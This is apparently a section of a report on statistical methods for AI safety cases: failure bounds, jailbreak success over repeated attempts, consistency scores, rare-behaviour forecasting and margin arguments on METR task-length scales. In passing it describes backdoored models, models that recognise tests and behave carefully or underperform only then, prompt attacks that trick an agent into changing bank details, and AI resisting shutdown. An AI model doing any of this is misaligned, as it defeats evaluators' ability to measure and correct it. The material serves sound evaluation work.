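The proof compares two models. One is always right. The other fails on a single block of consecutive inputs, placed at random, and is right everywhere else. Testers who never hit the block get the same results from both models, so they must give the same estimate of the number of failures. The block is just over twice as long as the tolerance, so no estimate can be within the tolerance of both zero and the block's length.

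For example, suppose each of the agent's tasks carries a ten-digit reference number, and the faulty version fails on 1,001 consecutive numbers. The testers want to count the failures to within 500. Even with 2.5 million tests, they have about a three in four chance of missing the block. If they miss it, both versions pass every test and get the same estimate, which can't be within 500 of both 0 and 1,001. So if each version is equally likely, the testers are wrong at least about three times in eight. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because every earlier result was a pass. Knowing that the model is simple doesn't help either, because the faulty version needs only two extra comparisons, one for each end of the block.

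The 3/n bound still holds here. If numbers arrive at random, a block of 1,001 failing numbers out of 10 billion gives a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million, far below the agent's limit. That rate no longer applies if a fraudster finds the block and goes back to it every time.

This worst-case result does not show that real models fail this way. Wu and colleagues prove it for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and only expect something similar for language models. But a model with a backdoor does fail this way, because someone has trained it to behave normally except when it receives a secret phrase.

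Testers can prove more if they know that any faulty model must fail on many inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a program that reports whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. If it uses the wrong positions, it gives the wrong answer for exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will expose it. Nobody knows of such a guarantee for language models. For a "never" claim, the company should therefore rely on ordinary software around the model, such as the proposed rule that releases private details only to an address already on file, because engineers can read and check its code.

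### The chance of leaving the tested scope

Even a perfect trial covers only the kinds of use that the testers had in mind. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, bring the other uses into the calculation:

chance of a dangerous failure ≤ (failure rate in scope × share of uses in scope) + share of uses out of scope

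The second term counts every out-of-scope use as a failure. This is deliberately pessimistic, because nobody can collect a representative sample of such uses.

One example is software that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany and may miss no more than 0.2% of them. A car might cross into France, or the authorities might redesign the sign. If 0.05% of uses fall outside the scope for such reasons, the tests have to show a failure rate of at most about 0.15%, rather than 0.2%. Experts have to estimate the out-of-scope share partly by judgement, and it rises over time as streets and signs change, so the same test results support a weaker claim each year.

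Even a small share of out-of-scope tasks can use up the agent's whole limit of 20 per million. If 5 tasks per million are out of scope, the tests must support a limit of 15 per million, which takes 200,000 tasks without a failure. If the company launches a new product that accounts for 1 task in 10,000, that adds 100 out-of-scope tasks per million, five times the whole limit. No amount of testing on the old products can make up for this, so the company has to test the new product or send those tasks to its staff.

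A system can also detect some out-of-scope uses as they happen. A car's satellite position shows whether it has left Germany, and engineers can estimate how often that check works. Kläs and colleagues recommend using software that judges more generally whether an input looks unfamiliar, but they think it questionable to quantify its benefit, again because nobody has a representative sample of what it should catch. For the agent, the equivalent of the satellite check would be to compare each request with a list of tested products and languages and send everything else to an employee.

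Kläs and colleagues deal with mistakes in the test data in much the same way, by adding them to the failure rate. With 100,000 test images and a confidence level of 99.99%, the stop-sign software passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. If 1 label in 1,000 may be wrong, it has to miss fewer than 64.

### Repeated tests, attackers and models that recognise tests

The agent's testers might produce 150,000 tasks by writing ten versions of each of 15,000 tasks. If the agent handles all ten versions of a task in the same way, the trial contains only 15,000 independent tests, and the upper bound is 200 errors per million instead of 20. In practice the versions will agree only some of the time, so the true bound lies between the two. Reworded tasks also make a sequential test stop too soon, because it counts each version as new evidence. Wu's common pool and the in-scope part of Kläs's formula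 also need independent tests. The Bonferroni correction still works when the tests for different abilities are related, but the Simes correction may not. The safest course is to count only the original tasks.

Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose 1 wording in 50,000 tricks the agent into changing a customer's bank details. Ordinary customers would hardly ever use such a wording, but a fraudster with a program that tries 50,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on every account. The clean-run and sequential bounds remain correct for ordinary customers but are almost no use for estimating the risk from the fraudster. In the common pool, the fraudster can pick the environment where the agent is weakest. In Kläs's formula, the share of out-of-scope uses rises because fraudsters look for them.

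The company can bound the rate of successful attacks by treating each whole attack as one trial. If 60 separate teams each spend a week trying to fool the agent and all of them fail, the upper bound is about 5% of attacks by similar teams. This is much weaker than a bound of 20 per million, but it measures the risk from attacks, which is what the company needs to know. It applies to real attackers only if the teams are as good as they are. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testers have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, which may be feasible against amateurs but is much harder against a state.

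They also warn that a model might recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of its test tasks and is careful only on those. Only the other 15,000 of the 150,000 tests are then informative, and the bound rises to 200 per million. If it recognises every test, the results put no limit on its failure rate in real use, however many tests there are. This is the hidden block from Wu's proof, with all of the agent's real work inside it. In Kläs's terms, every real task is out of scope. The sequential test would still pass the agent after 252,000 clean tasks, and correcting for multiple abilities would not help either.

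Statistical methods can't correct for this, because the testers don't know what share of the tests the model recognises. The company can make the tests harder to recognise by giving the agent real customer requests. Employees would still make the decisions, and the company would compare the agent's proposed actions with theirs. The agent might still notice that its refunds never go through. A stronger check would be to let it act on a small share of real tasks, with low limits on refunds, and have auditors review every task.

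## Ways to report evidence other than average scores

An average failure rate is the chance that the system fails a randomly chosen task. Readers can't tell from it whether the failures are spread thinly over all tasks or come from a few tasks that the system fails every time. They also can't tell how likely a failure becomes when somebody makes repeated attempts.

### One attempt and many attempts

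Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) succeed in getting help with chemical weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, the chance is 5.7% per attempt. If every attempt had the same chance p, whatever had happened before, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

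1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt on Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.943^20, or about 69%. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a rate of 1.4% per attempt, the chance over 20 attempts would be about 25%.

Real attempts are not independent, though, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Suppose attackers know ten methods, one of which works 57% of the time while the other nine never work. The average is still 5.7%. An attacker who picks one method at random and repeats it 20 times has about a 10% chance of success, because nine of the ten methods never work. An attacker who uses the 20 attempts to try each method twice has an 82% chance. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be better than their first.

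The formula can describe a typical attacker poorly, as Gray Swan's contest figures show. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, anyone who sent 1,200 messages would almost certainly have succeeded, yet only 1,179 people succeeded even once. Many of the others may have given up early, so the totals don't separate skill from persistence.

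A safety case should report the measured share of attackers who succeed within, for example, 1, 5, 20 and 100 attempts, alongside the success rate per attempt. It must also define an attempt. Gray Swan's contests count every message as an attempt, which makes the success rate look much lower than counting each conversation would.

### Consistency scores

For ordinary users, by contrast, it matters how many tasks a system gets right on every attempt. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

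If a model gets c of n tries right, the chance that k tries drawn from them are all right is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets 5 of 6 tries right has an average score of 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those tries leave out the wrong answer, so its consistency score over four tries is 33%. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a group gives the chance that all 16 tries, four per question, are right.

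The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 86% on whole groups. Small differences between models on single tries became large ones on groups. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on groups.

Assuming that tries are independent would again give the wrong answer. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right, so 16 independent tries would all be right 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%, because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Failures carried over much less from one variant of a question to the next. Among the top 12 models, in most groups of four variants with any failure, the model made errors on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. This suggests that the customer-account agent's testers would learn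 much more from rewording a task than from repeating it, though that may not hold for longer work, since these were short puzzles.

The remedy also depends on whether the agent fails a given task every time or only sometimes. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the group scores came from questions that a model always failed, and half from questions it failed only sometimes. If the agent's errors are occasional, the company could run the agent twice on each large refund and send cases where the two results differ to an employee, but this would not catch errors the agent makes every time.

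These scores are not failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several older models had already failed. The scores also can't be used to tell whether people are more consistent than the models. Human testers answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, but no one answered the same question twice. A company that wants to compare the agent's consistency with its employees' would have to give them the same task several times, far enough apart that they don't remember it.

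### Pooling results from a few tests

Testing an agent on one complex task can cost hundreds of dollars, so an author may have fewer than 20 results for each kind of task. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a method from AISI for learning more from such results. The method is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a prior (a statement of which success rates are plausible before the test) and updates it with the results. It is also hierarchical, meaning that it accounts for how repeats are grouped within tasks and tasks within broader domains.

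In its simplest form, the model has two lines:

correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

logit(p_j) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line treats the n_j tests in a domain as draws with the same success rate, p_j. The logit in the second line, ln(p/(1 − p)), converts a rate between 0 and 1 into a number of any size. μ is the typical logit across domains, and σ is how much domains differ. The computer estimates μ, σ and every p_j together, so results from one domain affect the estimates for the others.

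As a simplified example, suppose the agent succeeds about 90% of the time on most kinds of task, and those kinds are similar enough that this background knowledge counts as 20 tests, 18 of them successful. The agent then handles 7 of 10 dead customers' accounts correctly. The raw score is 70%, but the pooled estimate is (7 + 18)/(10 + 20), or 83%. If it had handled 70 of 100 correctly, the pooled estimate would be 73%, because the background knowledge has less influence when the sample is larger.

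Pooling assumes that the kinds of task are similar. If bereavement cases are harder, the 83% is too optimistic, and pooling has hidden a weakness that the safety case should expose. An author should report the raw score next to the pooled one, and keep a kind of task separate if there is a specific reason to expect the system to do worse on it.

The first line of the model is also too simple for many agents. When Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on 165 agent tasks, repeating each ten times, most tasks either succeeded every time or failed every time. Giving each task its own success rate fit the results much better. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, likewise found that repeated evaluations often vary more than the simple model predicts, especially for agents. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared how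 much estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning changed with the amount of data. Estimates from hierarchical models changed a quarter as much as those from the cluster bootstrap, a common method that resamples whole groups of results.

Bayesian analysis is helpful when a threshold is arbitrary. Suppose a developer would worry about a model that answers 25% of a test's questions correctly. Scores of 24.9% and 25.1% are practically the same evidence, but a simple cutoff would treat them in opposite ways. The author can instead report, for example, a 40% chance that the true rate is above 25%, and the board can decide whether that chance is too high.

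The way the HiBayES paper handles overall scores would be risky in a safety case, where the weights have to come from how people will use the system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and the reasoning set was over five times as large. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, while the hierarchical estimate falls midway between the two domain scores. Both are too high for a company whose requests are nine-tenths coding and one-tenth reasoning, which should expect about 51%.

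The other is Luettgau and colleagues' rule for calling two models equivalent, which applies when the range of plausible scores for one model lies entirely inside the range for the other. But under this rule, equivalence becomes easier to claim the less testing someone does. For example, a model that gets 8 of 10 tasks right has a plausible range of roughly 48% to 94%, and the range for almost any decent competitor would fit inside it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend the safer approach of fixing a margin beforehand, as in a non-inferiority test.

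Critics of Bayesian methods often object that the choice of prior is subjective. The HiBayES paper replies that the analyst at least has to state this assumption, so others can challenge it. That is fair, but readers also need to know whether the prior affects the result, so the author should repeat the analysis with a more pessimistic prior and report both results.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

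A trial without failures can still contain warning signs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measured it for a small set of requests and used the highest values to forecast the worst case among many more:

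1. Measure the elicitation probability, p, of each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score at least ψ.
4. Set S to 1/n, where n is the number of requests in real use, and read off the score of the worst one.

If the line fits, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the worst request's probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of making the agent change a stranger's bank details, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has moved from −6 to −4, a third of the distance to zero, so the forecast moves it a third of the remaining distance with each further tenfold increase.

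| Number of requests | Chance of failure on the worst request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the testers had sent each of the 1,000 requests once, they would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts mainly on attempts to get instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models released in 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, including test sets of only 100 requests, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. Forecasts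 were too low, the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of n requests produces the behaviour when a user sends each of them once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

This can be high even if no single request is dangerous.

The forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. Fraudsters break this assumption when they change their wording in response to the agent. The method also works only for a behaviour that someone has already identified. Because it relies on ten data points, its forecasts are sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test set. The checks covered extrapolations of no more than a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test requests to the agent's 10 million tasks a year would require a ten-thousandfold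 extrapolation.

Another limit is the amount of sampling required. If the unwanted output is one fixed sentence, testers can calculate its probability directly from the model. For anything less specific, Jones and colleagues had to collect 100 to 500 answers to each request. The agent's command to change bank details is short and fixed, but a model that reasons in writing before it acts could arrive at that command through countless different chains of reasoning, so testers would still need to sample.

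### Estimating how often new kinds of failure will appear

The company can also ask how often the agent will fail in ways that nobody has seen. Barrett and colleagues argued that nobody can properly estimate the risk of a harm nobody has thought of. That is true of how bad the harm will be, but testers can estimate how often something new will turn up. The Good-Turing rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the kinds of failure that testers have seen exactly once:

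chance that the next task shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / tasks tested

Suppose testers run 5,000 exploratory tasks and record every failure, including minor ones such as calling a customer by the wrong name. Twelve kinds of failure appear exactly once. The estimated share of further tasks that will show a new kind of failure is then 12/5,000, or 0.24%.

To see why this works, we can set aside each of the 5,000 tasks in turn and ask whether it would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. Exactly 12 would have. That number could easily have been 6 or 20 by chance, so a careful author would report a range of about 0.1% to 0.4%.

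At 10 million tasks a year, 0.24% is 24,000 tasks. These might be thousands of different failures or a handful that each happen thousands of times. The rule doesn't show which, or how many would be serious. The agent's safety case allowed unlisted failures to cause only 50 serious errors a year, so unless nearly all the new failures were trivial, this much exploration would be far too little to support that claim.

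The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a "kind". If one tester records "refunded a kettle twice" and "refunded a toaster twice" as separate kinds, while another records both as "refunded an item twice", the first tester will count more kinds seen only once and get a higher estimate. The testers should agree on the categories before they start, and a second person should sort the failures independently.

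The exploratory tasks also have to be a random sample of real ones. Testers who hunt for strange cases will find more new failures than customers would, and testers who stick to familiar requests will find fewer. The rule doesn't work at all for fraudsters, because they try to invent something that wasn't in the sample. If every kind of failure has appeared at least twice, or if there were no failures, the estimate is zero. That isn't credible, so the author should use the upper bound for a run with no failures instead.

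### Combining earlier evidence with a clean run

Completing 150,000 tasks without a serious error was enough to support the agent's limit of 20 serious errors per million tasks at 95% confidence, but that calculation left out what the company knew before the trial. The company might have known, for example, that the agent had a simple design or had done well in another country. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an author count such evidence without claiming to know more than they do.

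An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible error rate, and no expert can defend that much detail. The conservative version needs only one statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is no higher than 9 per million". Of all the priors that fit this statement, it uses the one least favourable to the system. That prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 9 per million and the other 10% just above the limit of 20 per million, because rates just above the limit are the unacceptable ones that an error-free test run is least able to rule out.

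Let c be the confidence before the trial, g the rate in the statement and L the limit. After n clean tasks, the chance that the true rate is within the limit is at least:

c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − L)^n]

The table gives the length of the clean run needed to raise this chance to 95%.

| Confidence before the trial that the rate is no higher than 9 per million | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
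| 50% | 268,000 |
| 70% | 191,000 |
| 80% | 142,000 |
| 90% | 68,000 |

Good earlier evidence can cut the length of the trial by more than half. But with only moderate confidence beforehand, the company needs more than 150,000 tasks, even though it has more evidence than before. This is because the conservative method guarantees at least a 95% chance that the agent is within the limit if the statement is true, while 95% confidence from a clean run alone doesn't necessarily mean a 95% chance.

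The weak point is the statement made before the trial. If the engineers got the figure of 9 per million from the tasks in the clean run, they would be using the same evidence twice. They need to write down the statement and the reasons for it before testing starts. The trial tasks must also be independent and typical of real use. The formula no longer applies after even one serious error.

An earlier method by Dong and colleagues combined such prior knowledge with operating data but didn't say where the prior knowledge should come from. For image classifiers, they now propose obtaining it by testing many slightly altered copies of known inputs and weighting the results by how often each sort of input occurs in use. This assumes that small changes to a picture don't change the right answer. In a customer's message, adding the word "not" can reverse what the agent should do, so the approach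 would need a lot of adapting for language models.

### Expert judgement and words for probability

Some claims have almost no test data behind them. For example, the company assumed that the agent would have a mass failure once in 20 years, or a 5% chance per year. Somebody has to judge whether that assumption is reasonable. An unstructured meeting is a poor way to do this because people tend to shift towards the opinion of whoever speaks first or ranks highest.

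When experts estimate a risk through a structured process, each writes down a probability and the reasons for it before any discussion. A facilitator then circulates the answers without names, the group discusses the reasons, and everyone privately gives a final figure. Suppose five security specialists put the chance of a mass failure in the first year at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The average is 10% and the median is 2%, and neither is a good summary. The specialist who answered 40% may have misread the question or may know of an attack the others have missed, so the author should report all five figures and explain the outlier.

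Disagreement this wide is realistic. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, in which specialists disagreed substantially about how much AI adds to biological risks. Agreement can also be misleading if the experts have all read the same few papers.

The company can test its experts by including some questions whose answers will be known early in the trial, such as whether the agent will make more than three errors in its first month. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the expert's probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent does make more than three errors, an expert who answered 10% scores 0.81 and one who answered 60% scores 0.16, so the second did better. The board can then give more weight to experts with low scores over many questions. This assumes that people who predict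 ordinary errors well also predict disasters well, which is hard to check because disasters are rare.

Words are worse than numbers for describing a risk unless the author defines them, because two reviewers can agree on a phrase while their estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold. The United Nations' climate panel uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. Both scales are also too coarse for safety work. The climate panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%, and a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe would be intolerable in most industries. An author who calls a risk "very low" should give the range it stands for, perhaps less than 1 in 10,000 a year, and set that range before anyone makes an estimate.

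### What a reader needs to check the result

Developers often leave out details that outsiders need to judge a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company had turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge into an open-ended one. This probably improved the test, but readers can't interpret the score without a clear account of what changed.

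STREAM is a reporting standard, which its authors drew up with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers tests of chemical and biological abilities, though most of it would suit any test. Among other things, it asks a developer to report:

- which threat the test relates to, and what result would rule the dangerous ability in or out
- a sample question, the number of questions and the scoring method
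- how far human graders agreed with each other, or whether anyone checked an automatic grader against people
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and what testers did to bring out its full ability
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results
- how people performed on the same test, or why a human comparison was not feasible
- what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down beforehand
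- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them

The last item would have brought out the initial disagreement in Anthropic's staff survey on automated research.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for benchmark scores, so an author who uses other kinds of evidence has to add some details.

| Evidence | What else the author should publish |
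|---|---|
| Success over many attempts | The definition of an attempt, and the number of attempts each attacker made |
| Consistency score | The number of tries, and how many tasks failed every time |
| Hierarchical model | Raw scores, the prior, and results under a more pessimistic prior |
| Forecast from the worst cases | The ten highest probabilities, and how far the forecast goes beyond the test |
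| Good-Turing estimate | The rules for sorting failures, and the number of kinds seen once |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The statement made before the trial, its date and the evidence for it |
| Expert judgement | Every expert's figure, the reasons, and the numerical meaning of each word |

Several of these items are only credible if an outsider can confirm when the author wrote them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep secure registers where researchers file their plans before collecting data on dangerous abilities. A full description of a weapons test might help someone build the weapon. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body and publish that body's statement in the report. They also stress that STREAM measures how well a developer has reported a test, not how good the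 test was. A developer could meet every requirement with a test far too easy to reveal the danger, but a knowledgeable reader could then see the problem from the report.

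## Arguing from a safety margin

A developer may not know exactly how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, but may still have good reason to think that the present model falls well short. In a margin-based argument, the developer claims that this gap is large enough to allow for uncertainty about both the model's capability and the level where harm may begin. The developer can estimate that level as a wide range rather than a sharp threshold, provided the model is below the bottom of the range.

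Arguing from a safety margin is a kind of inability argument, so it suits abilities that a model should not have, such as breaking into a company's network by itself.

### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

The method comes from the laboratories that look after America's nuclear weapons. They have to judge every year whether the weapons would still work, but the country stopped test explosions in 1992. Eardley (2005), writing for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, explained that the moratorium rules out checking the weapons directly. The three laboratories began using an alternative called "quantification of margins and uncertainties" (QMU) in 2001, according to the National Academies' 2009 review, *Use of the QMU Methodology*.

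QMU divides the explosion into stages and asks whether each stage will produce enough for the next one to work. In a typical weapon, a first explosion (the primary) sets off a larger one (the secondary). Let V be the best estimate of the least energy the primary will release, and T the best estimate of the minimum that the secondary needs. The margin M and the uncertainty U are then:

M = V − T

U = U₁ + U₂

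U₁ is how far the primary's true output might fall below V, and U₂ is how far the true minimum might lie above T. If M/U is greater than 1, the lowest plausible energy output of the primary is still more than the secondary could plausibly need.

The National Academies found the method sound and valuable, but thought a ratio barely above 1 was not enough, because the true values might lie outside the estimated ranges and the laboratories had not agreed whether an uncertainty meant one standard deviation or two. The review also warned that a few ratios cannot convey everything an assessor needs to know. Expert judgement remained essential because the list of stages to check was incomplete and the simulations contained four adjustable parameters that stood in for physics nobody fully understood.

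A thin margin can result from a deliberate design choice. According to the National Academies, the W88 warhead had a small margin in its primary even under the best circumstances, because its designers wanted a high yield for its weight.

In one of the review's invented examples, 90% of a batch of devices work and 10% don't, so using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. But if the devices are identical and the engineers are 90% sure that the design works, a second device adds nothing, because either both work or both fail. Doubts about an AI model's margin are mostly of the second kind. If there is a 10% chance that a model has passed the danger level, there is a 10% chance that every copy has.

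### Applying the method to a model

A weapon has to stay above its threshold, whereas an AI model has to stay below one, so the subtraction runs the other way. The author of the safety case can proceed in five steps:

1. Choose a scale that rises with the dangerous ability and can describe both the model and the danger.
2. Put a range on the danger level, using a risk model.
3. Measure the model, then correct for weak elicitation, meaning that testers may not have brought out the most the model can do.
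4. Add the progress expected before the next test, including the time needed to run that test and act on it.
5. Compare the highest plausible ability with the lowest plausible danger level.

Test results need a separate correction for weak elicitation because it biases them downward. Testers who use poor prompts or too little compute will underestimate what a model can do, and an attacker with better tools may get more out of it.

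### A worked example on METR's task-length scale

The best-known scale for this purpose is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced at the non-profit METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the model a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

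In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose a developer's best model has a 27-hour horizon, and the developer's analysts think a certain harm becomes possible at 432 hours, or about eleven weeks of one person's work. This danger level is invented, and in a real case it would be the hardest number to defend. The analysts admit the danger level could be wrong by a factor of 4 and their tests may have underestimated the model's horizon by a factor of 2.

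Because progress on this scale comes in doublings, it is convenient to measure everything in them:

- Margin: 432/27 = 16, which is 4 doublings.
- Uncertainty about the danger level: a factor of 4, which is 2 doublings.
- Possible under-elicitation: a factor of 2, which is 1 doubling.

So M = 4, U = 2 + 1 = 3 and M/U = 1.33. The danger level might be as low as 108 hours and the model's horizon as high as 54 hours, which leaves one doubling between them. At the November rate, the developer's models would make that doubling in 3.6 months, bringing M/U down to 1.

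The argument therefore has an expiry date, which is one of its main advantages. An ordinary claim that a model "cannot" do something gives a board no idea when to ask again. The National Academies likewise thought M/U most useful for tracking a weapon over time, for instance to decide when to replace ageing gas in one of its components. A model doesn't age this way, but its tools improve and the developer builds successors.

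The expiry date depends heavily on the rate of progress. In METR's 2025 data, the doubling time was about seven months over the long run and about four months in the later part. An author who used the seven-month figure today would set the expiry date nearly twice as far away as the four-month figure supports.

### Adding uncertainties or combining them in quadrature

Scientists often combine independent errors in quadrature, which means squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. Here that gives √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 instead of 3, so M/U rises to 1.79 and the argument holds for longer.

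| Months after the test | Time horizon | M | M/U, uncertainties added | M/U, uncertainties in quadrature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 4 | 1.33 | 1.79 |
| 3.6 | 54 hours | 3 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 7.2 | 108 hours | 2 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

With the terms added in quadrature, the ratio reaches 1 after a little over six months. A developer that tests its models twice a year would pass by this method but fail by simple addition, so the author has to justify the choice of method.

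Quadrature assumes that the errors are independent, so a large error in one will rarely coincide with a large error in the other. That is doubtful here, because analysts who don't understand how attackers would use the model may both test it badly and set the danger level too high. Under-elicitation isn't a random error either, since it can only make the model look less capable. Adding the uncertainties follows the National Academies' recommendation to work with bounds when uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge rather than random variation and no probability distribution is justified.

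Authors who use quadrature must also state how many standard deviations each factor represents. If the factors of 4 and 2 are each one standard deviation of a normal distribution on the doubling scale, a ratio of 1.79 means about a 3.7% chance that the model is already past the danger level. If they are each two standard deviations, the chance is less than 1 in 5,000.

Addition also helps with an objection to scales of AI ability in general. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale has equal steps, so a test can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. For example, nobody knows whether going from 1 hour to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 27 to 54.

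If the author adds the uncertainties, the verdict depends only on whether the highest plausible horizon is below the lowest plausible danger level. Here 54 hours is below 108 hours, and this order is the same whether the axis shows hours or doublings. The ratio M/U does depend on the axis. In hours, M is 432 − 27 = 405 and U is (432 − 108) + (54 − 27) = 351, so M/U is 1.15, compared with 1.33 in doublings. Neither ratio is more correct than the other, so a board should not treat 1.33 as a grade. Lewis's objection still applies to the expiry date, which assumes that progress along the scale will continue at a steady rate.

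### Errors in the scale itself

The worked example left out any error in the 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much the results depend on the human times, which METR had treated as exact. Some tasks had few human attempts, and METR had estimated the times for tasks where nobody had succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other.

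A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. Adding it raises U to 4.2 and lowers M/U to 0.95, so the argument in the worked example fails. The author might answer that part of the error cancels out. That holds if the analysts estimated the 432 hours by comparing the harmful project with METR's tasks, because an error in the human times would then move both numbers together, but not if they estimated it from how long a real criminal group took.

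The 50% success rate in the definition can also mislead. A model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't fail every longer task. METR's curve has roughly this form, where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% success and about 30 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.82. With the same b, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 432-hour task about 9% of the time. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the tasks anyone has tested, but if it held, an attacker who needs only one success in 20 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of getting it. When a single success is enough to cause the harm, the analysts should set the danger level at the task length where the model almost never succeeds,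 which leaves a much smaller margin.

### A margin argument that METR made

METR used this kind of argument in November 2025 to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months. One danger METR considered was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was AI that can acquire the resources it needs to run without people, and keep those resources when people try to shut it down.

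The measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR projected the horizon for April 2026 by combining many plausible starting points and growth rates. It also allowed for OpenAI having used a similar model internally about two months before the release. Only 2.5% of the projections were above 13 hours 25 minutes. Most other projection methods also gave an upper bound below 20 hours, and METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon was too short to pose either danger.

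METR didn't give an exact danger level or calculate M/U. But if 20 hours is the lowest plausible danger level, the margin was 2.9 doublings, and the worst-case projection used up 2.3 of them. M/U was therefore at least 1.25.

The case for putting the danger threshold above 20 hours relied on experience outside the tests. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when asked to stock a vending machine. On research speed, METR argued that if reviewing and correcting the AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time programmers would need to write it themselves, they can't become ten times faster until they stop checking most of it. Agents that often failed day-long tasks would not be reliable enough to leave mostly unchecked.

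METR then looked for ways in which it might have underestimated the model:

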